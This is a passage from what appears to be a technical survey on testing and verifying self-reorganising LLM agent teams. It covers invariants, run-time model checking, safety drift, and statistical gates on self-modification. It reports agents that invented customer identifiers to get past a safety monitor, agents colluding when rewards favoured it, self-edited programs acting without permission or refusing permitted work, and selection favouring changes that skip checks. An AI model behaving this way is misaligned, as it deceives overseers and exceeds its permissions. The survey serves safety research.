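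### Testing while the system is in use

Some faults are very hard to find before release, even with careful testing. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) examined 119 bug reports from users of ordinary applications, including OpenOffice and plugins for the programming tool Eclipse. They attributed about 30 percent of the faults to poor testing. The other 70 percent depended on conditions that developers could not reproduce or did not know about, or on one of too many combinations to test. The study covered only faults that had escaped testing, so these percentages do not apply to software faults in general.

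Field testing moves some of the tests to where people use the system. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017) points out that such tests use the real environment and real data, and can continue as both change. Netflix's engineers, for example, deliberately cause faults in the live service to study effects they could not study in a simulation. *A Survey of Field-Based Testing Techniques* (Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 80 studies of such methods.

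One advantage of field testing for systems that reconfigure themselves is that there are fewer cases to check, because, as Cheng and colleagues observe, many quantities that are open during development have definite values at run time. A tester can examine the pattern that the five agents have now and ignore the other million.

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, call for evidence that combines tests before release with new results from the running system. They require this evidence to be updated before the system starts work that the earlier evidence does not cover. The difficulty is finding time to do this. The fixer's split lasted for one bug report, which leaves no time for 300 trial runs. ATM's shadow run covers only five tasks, and by the exact version of the rule of three, five successes put the upper limit on the failure rate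 at 45 percent.

A test of a whole self-repairing system can also miss faults that the system compensates for. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (2016) calls this error masking and recommends testing the reorganising mechanism separately. For example, if the fixer has a bug that makes it damage database code, the orchestrator may split the fixer into specialists, which may then deliver a correct repair. The repair would pass its test, and the fixer would go back into service with the bug.

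### When the world changes around a fixed system

A team that never reorganises can also meet conditions it was not tested in. Even if the company keeps the team's configuration fixed, its customers' complaints and the outside services that the agents call can change. Weyns and colleagues note that components from other suppliers may change without notice to the system's owner. The faults that Gazzola and colleagues studied were in ordinary applications, so software can meet conditions that its testers missed even if it never reorganises itself.

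A system may then need to change its configuration to keep working. Munoz and Baudry describe a web server with one data server and no cache. It is handling 10 requests per second for five files when traffic jumps to 1,000 requests per second for 300 files. A fixed server would have to handle the surge with its existing setup, while an adaptive one can add a cache and more data servers, then remove them when the surge ends.

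The comparison between A and B also looks different once the difficulty of the work is taken into account. B receives the hardest reports, so its failure rate of 30 percent is not directly comparable with A's 0.1 percent. Suppose the single fixer would fail on 60 percent of those hard reports. After the redesign of the billing pages, a team that always stayed in configuration A would have a failure rate of

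0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 60% ≈ 12%

The team that reorganises itself has a failure rate of 6 percent, half that of the fixed team. Before the redesign, the fixed team's rate would have been about 0.7 percent, so a trial then would have been just as misleading about it.

The fixed team is still easier to test for such a shift, because engineers only need to add more hard reports to the trial. For the team that reorganises itself, they also need enough runs in the configurations that hard reports trigger. Unfamiliar work tends to trigger the least tested configurations, so engineers are often uncertain about both the work and the configuration at once. The company could find out whether the split does more good than harm by running both teams on the same hard reports.

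## Verifying a configuration that did not exist at design time

Tests provide evidence from the runs that engineers tried, while formal verification proves a statement about every run that a model of the system allows. In model checking, the most common method, engineers model the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a program searches the model for a path that breaks a stated property. If no such path exists, the property holds, as long as the model matches the system.

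When a system reorganises itself, engineers cannot describe the new configuration in advance. They can prove that a property holds in every reachable configuration, check each configuration once it exists, or verify the components separately and recheck only those that a change affects.

### A rule that covers every descendant

ATM, the system that splits overloaded agents, has a rule that no child agent may have a tool its parent lacked. Every split must satisfy

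tools(child) ⊆ tools(parent)

where ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one. If the first agent has the set of tools T₀, it follows that no descendant ever has a tool outside T₀. The statement is true of the first agent. If it is true of every agent in one generation, it is true of the next as well, because each child's tools are among its parent's, which are all in T₀. So it holds for every generation, however often the agents split.

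This is a proof by induction, and a property that every permitted step preserves is an inductive invariant. The proof covers any number of configurations because it doesn't depend on the task, the links between agents or the decisions of the language model. It holds only if ordinary code checks every split and every other operation that can give an agent a tool. A check on splits alone would not have caught the script that the database fixer saved in the bug-report team's shared folder.

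Some operations preserve an invariant that others break. Suppose the reader agent can post replies on a public bug tracker, the database fixer can read invoices, and the company wants no single agent to do both. Splitting an agent preserves this property, because if the agent lacks one of the tools, so do its children. Merging the reader with the database fixer breaks it by giving one agent both tools, even though the team gains no new tools.

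### Tools that build other tools

If one of an agent's tools runs code, the list of tools is a poor guide to what the agent can do, because it can write a program for almost any purpose without adding anything to the list.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict, for every agent and every input, whether the agent will run a harmful program. For example, suppose an agent runs a program attached to a bug report and, if that program finishes, runs another that deletes invoices. The agent is unsafe on exactly those reports whose attached program finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether the agent is safe on any given report would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. They also show that every proposed predictor is wrong about some agent, by constructing an agent that runs the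 predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

Real agents have limited memory and running time, so an algorithm can always find the answer in principle. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with a full description of the agent. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but all known methods can take exponentially long.

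These results apply to methods that must work for all agents. Engineers can still prove a particular agent is safe, or use a cautious filter that also blocks many harmless programs. Franco and Gershenson also define danger by what a program computes, whereas many practical restrictions limit its effects. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, no program can delete the invoices through that account. An invariant about permissions enforced by the database or operating system is therefore much stronger than one about a list of tools.

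### Harmless abilities that combine

Checking each agent's permissions separately is not enough either. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case has three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. In the bug-report team, the database fixer can read invoices and the reader can publish text, but neither can do both. If the orchestrator adds a link from the database fixer to the reader, the two can publish a customer's invoice. A diagram that shows only what each capability leads to on its own would not reveal this, because publishing an invoice requires both abilities.

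*Runaway Reaction* (2026) represents what a skill can do as all the ordered sequences of its capabilities, without repeats. A skill with capabilities a and b has four sequences: a, b, a then b, and b then a. Two such skills that share no capabilities have eight sequences when counted separately. Combining them gives four capabilities and 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences, of which 56 are new. Most of the new sequences are presumably harmless, but checking the two skills separately covers none of them.

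If a combination is safe in this sense, so is each of its parts, but a combination of safe parts can be unsafe. A split is therefore easier to verify than a merger or a new link. If engineers have shown that an agent can do no harm with any sequence of its tools, dividing those tools between two specialists adds no new sequences. The bug-report team started as three separate agents, so its engineers may never have checked all the team's tools together.

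### Checking a model while the system runs

Some properties depend on quantities that nobody knows before release, such as how often a tool fails. Engineers can leave these as blanks in the model, and the running system fills them in from its own measurements and repeats the verification.

Suppose the database fixer needs two tool calls to correct an invoice, one to fetch the record and one to store the new total. The company requires that at least 95 percent of corrections succeed. The model has four states: start, record fetched, done and failed. It is a discrete-time Markov chain, which means that the probability of each step depends only on the current state. In the notation of probabilistic model checkers, the requirement is

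P≥0.95 [F done]

or in words, the system eventually reaches the state "done" with probability at least 0.95.

| Situation | Probability of success | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls succeed 99% of the time | 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.0% | Holds |
| The second call drops to 95% | 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.1% | Fails |
| The system retries the second call once | 0.99 × (1 − 0.05²) = 98.8% | Holds |

When the second call becomes less reliable, the checker finds that the requirement fails. The system can then try remedies in the model before it changes anything in practice, and a single retry is enough to meet the requirement.

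The 98.8 percent figure is based on the assumption that the retry is independent of the first attempt. If the call failed because a server is down, an immediate retry will probably fail too. But the requirement still holds if the retry succeeds at least 19 percent of the time after a first failure.

### Measurements that lag behind

The model's success rates come from counting recent calls. Suppose the system uses the last 1,000 calls to each tool, and the second tool's true success rate falls suddenly from 99 to 95 percent. The system immediately fails its requirement, because without a retry the second tool needs a success rate of at least 0.95/0.99, or 96.0 percent. On average, the measured rate doesn't fall below that until about 760 of the 1,000 calls were made after the drop. Until then, the checker wrongly reports that the system meets its requirement, although its calculation is correct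 for the measured rates.

Using only the last 100 calls shortens the delay to about 76 calls but makes the estimate much noisier. Even when all 100 calls come from after the drop, there is a 44 percent chance that four or fewer fail and the checker still finds that the requirement holds. A tool that succeeds 97 percent of the time is good enough, but it would cause a false alarm in about 18 percent of 100-call samples.

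The structure of the model can also go out of date, a problem that Weyns and colleagues call model drift. If the orchestrator splits the fixer but the model still has only one fixer, the checker verifies a team that no longer exists. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to keep the model and the system consistent. The system can update the model after each change, or the controller can change the model first and have the system follow. Changing the model first also lets the checker reject a new structure before it takes effect. Neither method covers changes that bypass the controller, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

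### Assurance cases with gaps to fill

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that combines run-time verification with a proof made before release. ENTRUST produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At release, the argument has gaps where the evidence does not exist yet. After each reconfiguration, the system fills these gaps with new results from the model checker and stores that version of the argument.

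One of the two test systems is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. The vehicle can choose among 21 speeds and seven combinations of active sensors, which makes 147 configurations. From those that satisfy both requirements, the controller picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of penalties for energy use and slow travel.

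In one trial, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements per second to one. The controller checked all the configurations, replaced sensor 3 with sensor 1 and raised the speed to 3.2 metres per second. With its old configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres.

If the controller cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds, it must stop the vehicle. Calinescu and colleagues proved before release that it does this whatever the configuration. They also proved some general properties, such as that the controller never gets stuck and that it carries out every plan it makes. The part of the argument about stopping was therefore complete at release, and the run-time results complete the parts about measurements, energy and cost. Other systems could copy this design,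 because a proven fallback limits the harm if the run-time check finds no solution or takes too long. The design requires a safe state, which for the bug-report team might mean holding all patches until a person looks at them.

The other test system trades currency. It uses six services, such as market data and order placement, and chooses between two suppliers for each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations. At least 90 percent of runs must succeed, and the services may take no more than five seconds in total. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the system skips the step that places orders, so it doesn't trade on outdated prices.

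Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. But the time grows exponentially with system size, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. At 10 milliseconds each, roughly the vehicle's rate, checking the 4,096 link patterns of four agents would take 41 seconds, and checking the million patterns of five agents would take nearly three hours. A useful model of an agent would probably also take longer to check than a model of a sensor.

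In every trial with changing conditions, the controller made the right choice, but the developers simulated those conditions and ran the tests themselves. ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements are right and that the controlled system works correctly apart from the changes in the model. Calinescu and colleagues say they had not yet gathered the industrial evidence they would need before approaching a regulator.

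ENTRUST automates part of the continual updating of evidence that Weyns and colleagues call perpetual assurances. They list ten requirements for it, including that people can audit the evidence, that the checking does not interfere with the system's normal work, and that the checking tools have assurance of their own. ENTRUST relies on its model checkers' long record of successful use for this last assurance. Weyns and colleagues also expect that people may have to supply some of the evidence, which would be difficult when a system reconfigures within two seconds.

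### Contracts, and rechecking only what changed

Re-verifying a whole system after every change is wasteful if most of it has stayed the same. Engineers can instead give each component a contract, which sets out the assumptions made about the component's surroundings and what the component guarantees when those assumptions hold. They verify each component against its own contract, then check that other components' guarantees satisfy its assumptions.

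The fixer's contract might assume that the reader's description reproduces the fault, and guarantee a patch that compiles. The tester's contract might assume that the patch compiles, and guarantee that the tester accepts only patches that pass the company's tests. If the orchestrator replaces the fixer with a better one, engineers need to verify only the new fixer and can reuse the results for the reader and the tester.

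Splitting the fixer into two specialists takes more work to verify. Each specialist needs its own contract, and engineers must also show that the two together still provide the fixer's original guarantee, because patches that compile separately may not compile together.

*A Multi-agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures* (Johnson, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) describes a framework that automates re-verification when a component changes. The framework represents a system as a tree, with the basic components at the bottom and combinations of them higher up. Each component and each combination has its own small program (not a language model) that monitors it. When a component changes, its program verifies it again and sends the result to the program for the combination that contains it. That program verifies the combination using the new result and the stored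 results for the other parts, and the process continues up the tree.

If eight components combine two at a time, the tree has 15 items to verify, but a change to one component requires only four checks: the component and the three combinations that contain it. When a component is added or removed, the checks start from the combination that gained or lost it. Engineers can also program the framework to report a change further up the tree only if the component no longer meets its requirement. Johnson and colleagues applied the framework to the control software of an industrial sorting system.

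The method saves work only if the tree includes every dependency. If the fixer retrained the language model it shares with the tester, a framework that didn't track that model would keep using an outdated result for the tester. Contracts for the old and new configurations also don't cover the switch between them, whereas Cheng and colleagues require a system's properties to hold before, during and after a change.

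### Why several agents are harder to verify than one

Agents that work at the same time are hard to verify together because their possible states multiply. If each agent can be in ten states, two agents have 100 joint states and six have a million. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026) collects results from theoretical computer science on how much harder this makes verification.

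| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does one agent's model satisfy a property? | Polynomial time in the size of the model |
| Do several agents running together satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models |
| Can a group of agents force an outcome if all of them can see the full state? | Polynomial time in the size of the joint model, for simple properties |
| Can they force it if they cannot see one another's state but remember everything they have seen? | Undecidable: no algorithm answers every case |

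The joint model in the third row can be enormous because it already contains the multiplied states. For a richer language of properties, the same question becomes 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time required can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

Dantas and colleagues consider the last row the realistic case for language-model agents, because such agents do not observe one another's internal reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, since real agents have limited memory. Like Franco and Gershenson's limits, limited memory can make the question answerable in principle without making it practical to answer.

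The survey by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies, of which two verify systems with several agents. Both avoid the harder problem by modelling the whole system as a single automaton. None of the 38 offers a way to prove, before execution, that a plan assembled during a run is safe, or a general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents. Verifying agents separately cannot rule out collusion, failures that spread from one agent to the next, or misplaced trust between agents. The survey lists contracts between language-model agents as future work. It may have missed some studies, since one reviewer made the original selection and a later check found that 11 relevant records had been left out.

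Some checks of a team's structure are already fast. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, verifies workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. In a test on 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27 percent, and 55 percent broke a rule about human approval. An orchestrator could run such a check each time it proposes a new team, as long as the proposal is a complete graph. Dantas and colleagues suggest that a tool could also check each new node and link as the graph grows, or that engineers could verify templates in advance, so that every team built from a template inherits its proof.

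### Why language models are hard to verify

All these methods require a precise statement of the property, but people usually give agents their requirements in ordinary language. Language models can translate such requirements into formal notation, but they often get the meaning wrong. On a benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. Newer models may do better, but if a translation is wrong, the checker can correctly prove the wrong property. In a separate test with another formal language, asking the user about ambiguous phrases raised accuracy from 44.4 to 86.1 percent.

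The methods also need a model of the system's behaviour that is small enough to analyse. ENTRUST's vehicle is easy to model because whether it meets its requirements depends only on a few numbers for each sensor, such as its rate, accuracy and energy use. But a language model's next step can depend on every word in its context. Dantas and colleagues count about 100,000 possible choices at each step, roughly the size of the model's vocabulary.

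A small model of an agent has to treat many situations as the same state, such as "record fetched", and use the same probabilities for all of them. The 99 percent success rate in the invoice example is an average over easy and hard requests. If the fixer splits into specialists and one gets most of the hard requests, that average may no longer apply, even if the tool hasn't changed.

One way around this is to learn the model from past runs. ProbGuard builds a Markov chain from an agent's recorded behaviour and estimates the probability that the agent is heading for a violation. In tests with household agents it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and in simulated driving it gave warnings up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. According to the survey, nobody has evaluated it on more than one agent. A configuration the orchestrator has just created also has no past runs to learn from.

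Contracts are difficult for a similar reason. Ordinary code can check whether a patch compiles, but checking whether a description captures what the customer meant is much harder, and the reader will sometimes get it wrong. If each of four agents satisfies its contract in 95 percent of runs, and their failures are independent, all four do so in about 81 percent of runs (0.95⁴). Engineers may then have to settle for statistical certificates, which limit the probability of failure instead of ruling it out.

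Invariants hold most reliably, because a proof about permissions or the order of actions can allow for any output from the language model. AgentVerify, another system in the survey, represents the model as a component that may choose any available action, and verifies the control logic around it. Such a proof could show that the team never releases a patch before the tester approves it, even if the orchestrator created the fixer a minute earlier, but it could not show that the patch is correct.

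Enforcing such rules can also stop agents from doing useful work. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the check. The study used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated its figures. The loss may be avoidable. Agent-C replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task score from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

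## What repeated self-change does to safety, and how each change can be tested

Persistent changes can add up to safety drift. Researchers measure it by giving an agent the same dangerous tasks before and after a period of self-change and comparing how often it acts unsafely.

### Safety after harmless work

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in agents that change only their memory. Such an agent condenses each finished task into a short note and retrieves the three most relevant notes for each new task. The agents first gathered notes from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then faced two safety benchmarks for web use and one for household tasks. The table shows the attack success rate without and with the notes. This rate is the percentage of dangerous tasks on which the agent behaved unsafely.

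| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web part) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
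| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 11.9 percentage points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench. Some of the smaller rises could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 21 were rises. In a second setup, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. Their attack success rate rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level.

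Zhao and colleagues reviewed the cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attribute most of these to execution bias, their term for notes describing how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. A note about lighting a stove is harmless in a recipe, but it can also help an agent start a fire. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had previously failed at the dangerous task because of formatting errors, so part of the rise in unsafe responses reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness.

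The longer prompts do not explain the result. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's rate was 37 percent without notes, 51 percent with them, and 38 percent when the researchers replaced the notes with equally long extra instructions. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though every note was harmless by itself. Notes about past refusals reduced the loss of safety but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

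### Rewards that undo training

Drift can also come from feedback that rewards the wrong habit. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then gave the agent 1.2 units of reward for a correct answer to an easy problem and 5.0 for a hard one. They subtracted 0.7 units for each answer that used the tool and 0.2 for each that didn't. The agent worked through easy problems, where it rarely needed the tool, and kept a record of its rewards in its prompt.

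Over five rounds, the version trained by reinforcement learning went from using the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems to 17.2 percent, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. Accuracy fell from 62.4 to 49.0 percent for a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent for the model without this training. Han and colleagues conclude that the trained models ended up worse than the untrained one. The second trained version finished only 1.3 points below the untrained model, which is less than its scores varied between rounds, but both trained versions clearly lost the advantage that training had given them. The experiment is best read as a model of how a trained habit can wear off, since leaving out a tool is not in itself a safety failure.

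In a second experiment, which is closer to a safety problem, eight agents each decided whether to collude after training that discouraged it. In one version, collusion succeeded if at least four agents joined, and each colluder's capital was then multiplied by 1.2. If fewer joined, each colluder's capital was multiplied by 0.8. Agents that stayed out kept what they had.

With these payoffs, an agent gains on average from joining only if there is a greater than 50% chance that at least three of the other seven collude. If each of the seven colludes independently with probability q, then q must be above about 0.36. This threshold falls to 0.09 if collusion needs only two agents and rises to 0.91 if it needs all eight.

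With a threshold of four, the untrained agents colluded 76.8 percent of the time and the agents trained by reinforcement learning colluded 35.7 percent of the time, almost exactly at the tipping point. Over three rounds, collusion spread again at thresholds of two and four, but early failures discouraged it at six and eight. Learning from experience can therefore support or erode a safety rule, depending on whether agents benefit from breaking it.

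### Old scores that keep an unsafe program running

A program can also become unsafe because the rules around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that check permission before acting, partly to make them more efficient. The original program checks permission on every request. A more efficient version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This version passes every initial test.

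After four generations of edits, the researchers introduced a new way to withdraw permission that leaves the version number unchanged. Of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without permission. Those optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, while those optimised by Qwen3 Coder and all the original programs stayed correct.

Zhang and colleagues then used components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar project to test systems that store many versions in an archive and run the one with the best score. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program through 100 rounds of editing because it relied on scores recorded before the rule change, even though the archive contained a correct alternative. When the system rescored the archive with current tests, it chose a program that passed them in all 48 runs, but six of those programs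 were still unsafe on separately written tests.

Safety depends on which version of the program the system checks. In a related comparison of 72 runs, 22 unsafe programs remained in use when the system checked only the version that the next edit would start from. When it checked the version about to run, none of the programs in use were unsafe on the original tests.

A bad program may stay in service even after a test correctly fails it. If the current version and every proposed replacement fail, a common rule is to keep the current version. This left an unsafe program in service 14 times when GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair failed programs. Returning to the original version restored safety in all 14 cases, but this works only if the original still satisfies the current rules. If no stored version does, the system has to pause.

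Safety held in the main study when systems took these precautions. One system fully tested each version, and another returned only to versions that passed the current tests. Both ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43 percent less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. Self-improvement therefore does not have to erode safety, at least for small programs whose permissions have exact right answers.

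### Why selection can favour unsafe changes

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the repeated permission checks added to the resources the original program used, so an editor trying to reduce that use had a reason to remove them. Suppose the bug-report team's fixer proposes 100 changes to its own routines, and ten of them skip a permission check. Skipping the check saves time, so five of those ten improve the team's score, compared with nine of the other 90. The team keeps these 14 changes. Five of them, or 36 percent, skip a check, although only 10 percent of the proposals did.

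This selection effect can occur whenever some unsafe changes are useful and nobody scores their safety, even without an attacker or a preference for unsafe behaviour. If unsafe changes usually made tasks fail, the same process would remove them. Chen and colleagues therefore describe selection as a possible mechanism of drift and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that a dangerous tool that proves useful will stay in an agent's library for all later generations. They call this a capability ratchet and describe it as irreversible. That is too strong as a general claim, since a system can remove the tool or return to an earlier version if someone discovers the danger. But the tool's good record gives the system no reason to check it for dangers.

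Stopping a harmful action may also leave its cause in place. Suppose the fixer wrongly records that customers have approved direct edits to their invoices. It later writes a script based on this note, and the orchestrator copies the rule into the instructions for new specialists. A monitor then blocks one unauthorised edit, but the note, the script and the instructions all remain.

Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but demonstrating recovery requires checking every place where the cause could act again. They recommend letting the system resume learning after a repair and checking whether the bad behaviour returns. In their survey of 683 papers, they found little evidence of this kind.

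### Testing the same system again and again

A gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before the system adopts it. If 100 harmful changes each face a gate with a 5 percent false-pass rate, five pass on average. If the tests are independent, at least one passes with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Many self-improving systems use a weaker gate and keep any change that raises the score on a small set of problems. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good, but on ten of 40 problems one succeeds where the other fails. The new version then scores higher with probability 0.38, so the system adopts more than a third of such changes even though they bring no improvement.

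*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect on small Qwen2.5 models that could change only their own prompts. When no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied from run to run, agents using the usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh mathematics problems, 72 to 100 percent of those changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. With the paper's stricter gate, also called PACE, agents adopted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed within a point of the starting level.

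In another experiment, the starting prompt contained an instruction that greatly reduced accuracy, so removing it was a real improvement. PACE adopted only this change. An ordinary test on a fixed number of problems did equally well, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all. But PACE can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it needed about 18 percent fewer evaluations than the usual rule.

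### A bet that the new version is better

PACE runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The score starts at 1. PACE multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the new version succeeds and halves it each time only the old one does. It adopts the new version if the score reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ = 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. After one early loss, the new version needs ten wins.

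If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these disagreements. The average multiplier is then at most

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1

so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative, starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c. To see why, suppose the test ends as soon as the score reaches 20, and this happens with probability p. The average final score is then at least 20p, but it cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20.

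Such a test is called anytime-valid because the 5 percent limit on false passes holds however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. With an ordinary 5 percent test, if someone repeats it after every new result and stops at the first pass, the probability of a false pass keeps rising towards 1.

However, the gate can reject real improvements. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the score tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63 percent of the disagreements. A version that wins 60 percent is better than the old one but passes less than half the time, however long the trial. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would work better for this version, but it would then need roughly 150 disagreements to pass.

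The guarantee also applies to each proposed change separately, so five of 100 harmful changes could still pass on average. It does not cover every risk that arises when a system designs new changes after seeing its results on the same problems. Such a change may really do better on those 40 problems but no better on others. ZayxShawn argues from experiments, not a proof, that this causes little harm.

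### SEA and its error budget

*SGM* (2025), which describes a "statistical Gödel machine", limits the risk of adopting a harmful change, meaning one that makes the measured results worse, over a series of changes. It does this by dividing one error budget among all the tests. If the shares add up to 0.05, the probability of ever adopting a harmful change is at most 0.05, even if the tests are not independent.

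Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapts this idea for a system with no fixed limit on the number of changes. The system, SEA, gives the k-th test an allowance of

δₖ = 0.05 / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

The constant 3.39 makes the infinite series of allowances add up to 0.05. If it were replaced with 2, they would add up to 1.69 times that. SEA uses a different test from PACE, but PACE's betting rule shows how the required evidence would increase.

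| Test | Allowed chance of a false pass | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | 9 |
| 2nd | 0.61% | 13 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 21 |
| 100th | 0.0007% | 30 |

SEA keeps the base model fixed. It can change a scaffold and a small component that chooses among short strategy instructions, and a controller outside both decides which changes to accept. A change to the scaffold goes through these steps:

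1. The base model proposes a change to one of three settings: how long the agent may read files before it must edit one, how many steps it may take in total, or the strategy advice in its instructions.
2. If the error budget is spent or the proposal changes nothing, SEA keeps the current version.
3. The new version tries one task that earlier runs have shown to be solvable. If it shows no promise, SEA rejects it.
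4. The old and new versions work on the same batch of tasks, with matching random seeds and separate copies of the files.
5. SEA calculates a lower confidence bound on the average gain in reward, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. It lowers the bound further to allow for the way the edit shifts the distribution of rewards, and again if the old version's results show a trend over time.
6. SEA adopts the change if the bound is at least −0.02. Otherwise, it keeps the old version. Either way, it stores a certificate with the decision and the error allowance it used.

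Sengupta tested SEA on 52 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SEA solved 34 tasks with GPT-5.5 and 28 with GLM 5.2, while the same scaffold with SEA's algorithms switched off solved 29 and 24. However, Sengupta switched off the gate for scaffold changes in these runs because one round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for all the other components together.

In a separate run with GPT-5.5, this gate was the only algorithm switched on, and it accepted no changes. The agent therefore ran in the same configuration that had solved 29 tasks, but this time it solved 36. That seven-task difference is larger than the gain Sengupta attributes to the full system with either model. The results do not establish that SEA improves performance, and they provide almost no evidence about whether its scaffold gate can detect a good change.

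The gate may have accepted nothing because it is so strict. Under the published formula and default settings, a change tested on 52 tasks would have to raise the average reward by about 0.5, half of the full scale, to pass the first of its tests. Sengupta also describes the guarantee as a conjecture for a system that generates its own proposals and changes the conditions in which it is tested.

A simpler check within SEA, which tested a repair against recorded failures, was more informative. About half of the edits proposed in one part of the system could not be applied to the code, apparently because the model had copied plus and minus signs from a listing of changes. Removing the signs, which seemed the obvious repair, fixed none of 34 recorded failures, so SEA did not adopt it.

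### Harm outside the score

No gate can detect harm that its tests do not measure. The program that stored permissions passed its initial tests because none of them included the new way to withdraw permission. A smaller error budget would not have helped, since the program did use fewer resources and did pass.

Adding safety tests to a gate helps with known dangers, but the tests must then show that a change makes the system no less safe, as well as more useful. A small loss of safety is hard to rule out because a short trial can easily miss a rare failure, as tests before release can.

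Small losses can also add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. SEA's rule allows a loss of up to 0.02 per change, so ten accepted changes could lower the average reward by 0.2 without any false pass. Comparing each candidate with the originally released version as well would reveal this drift. A gate that examined each note separately would have found nothing wrong with the notes in Zhao and colleagues' study, so the safety tests need to run on the whole agent with its accumulated notes.

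### Auditing guardrails that change too

Safety checks can also change in response to new dangers. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs, called guardrail tools, to check whether an agent's planned actions are safe. EVOLVE combines each new tool with related ones from its library, audits the result, and repairs any faults before the tool can be reused.

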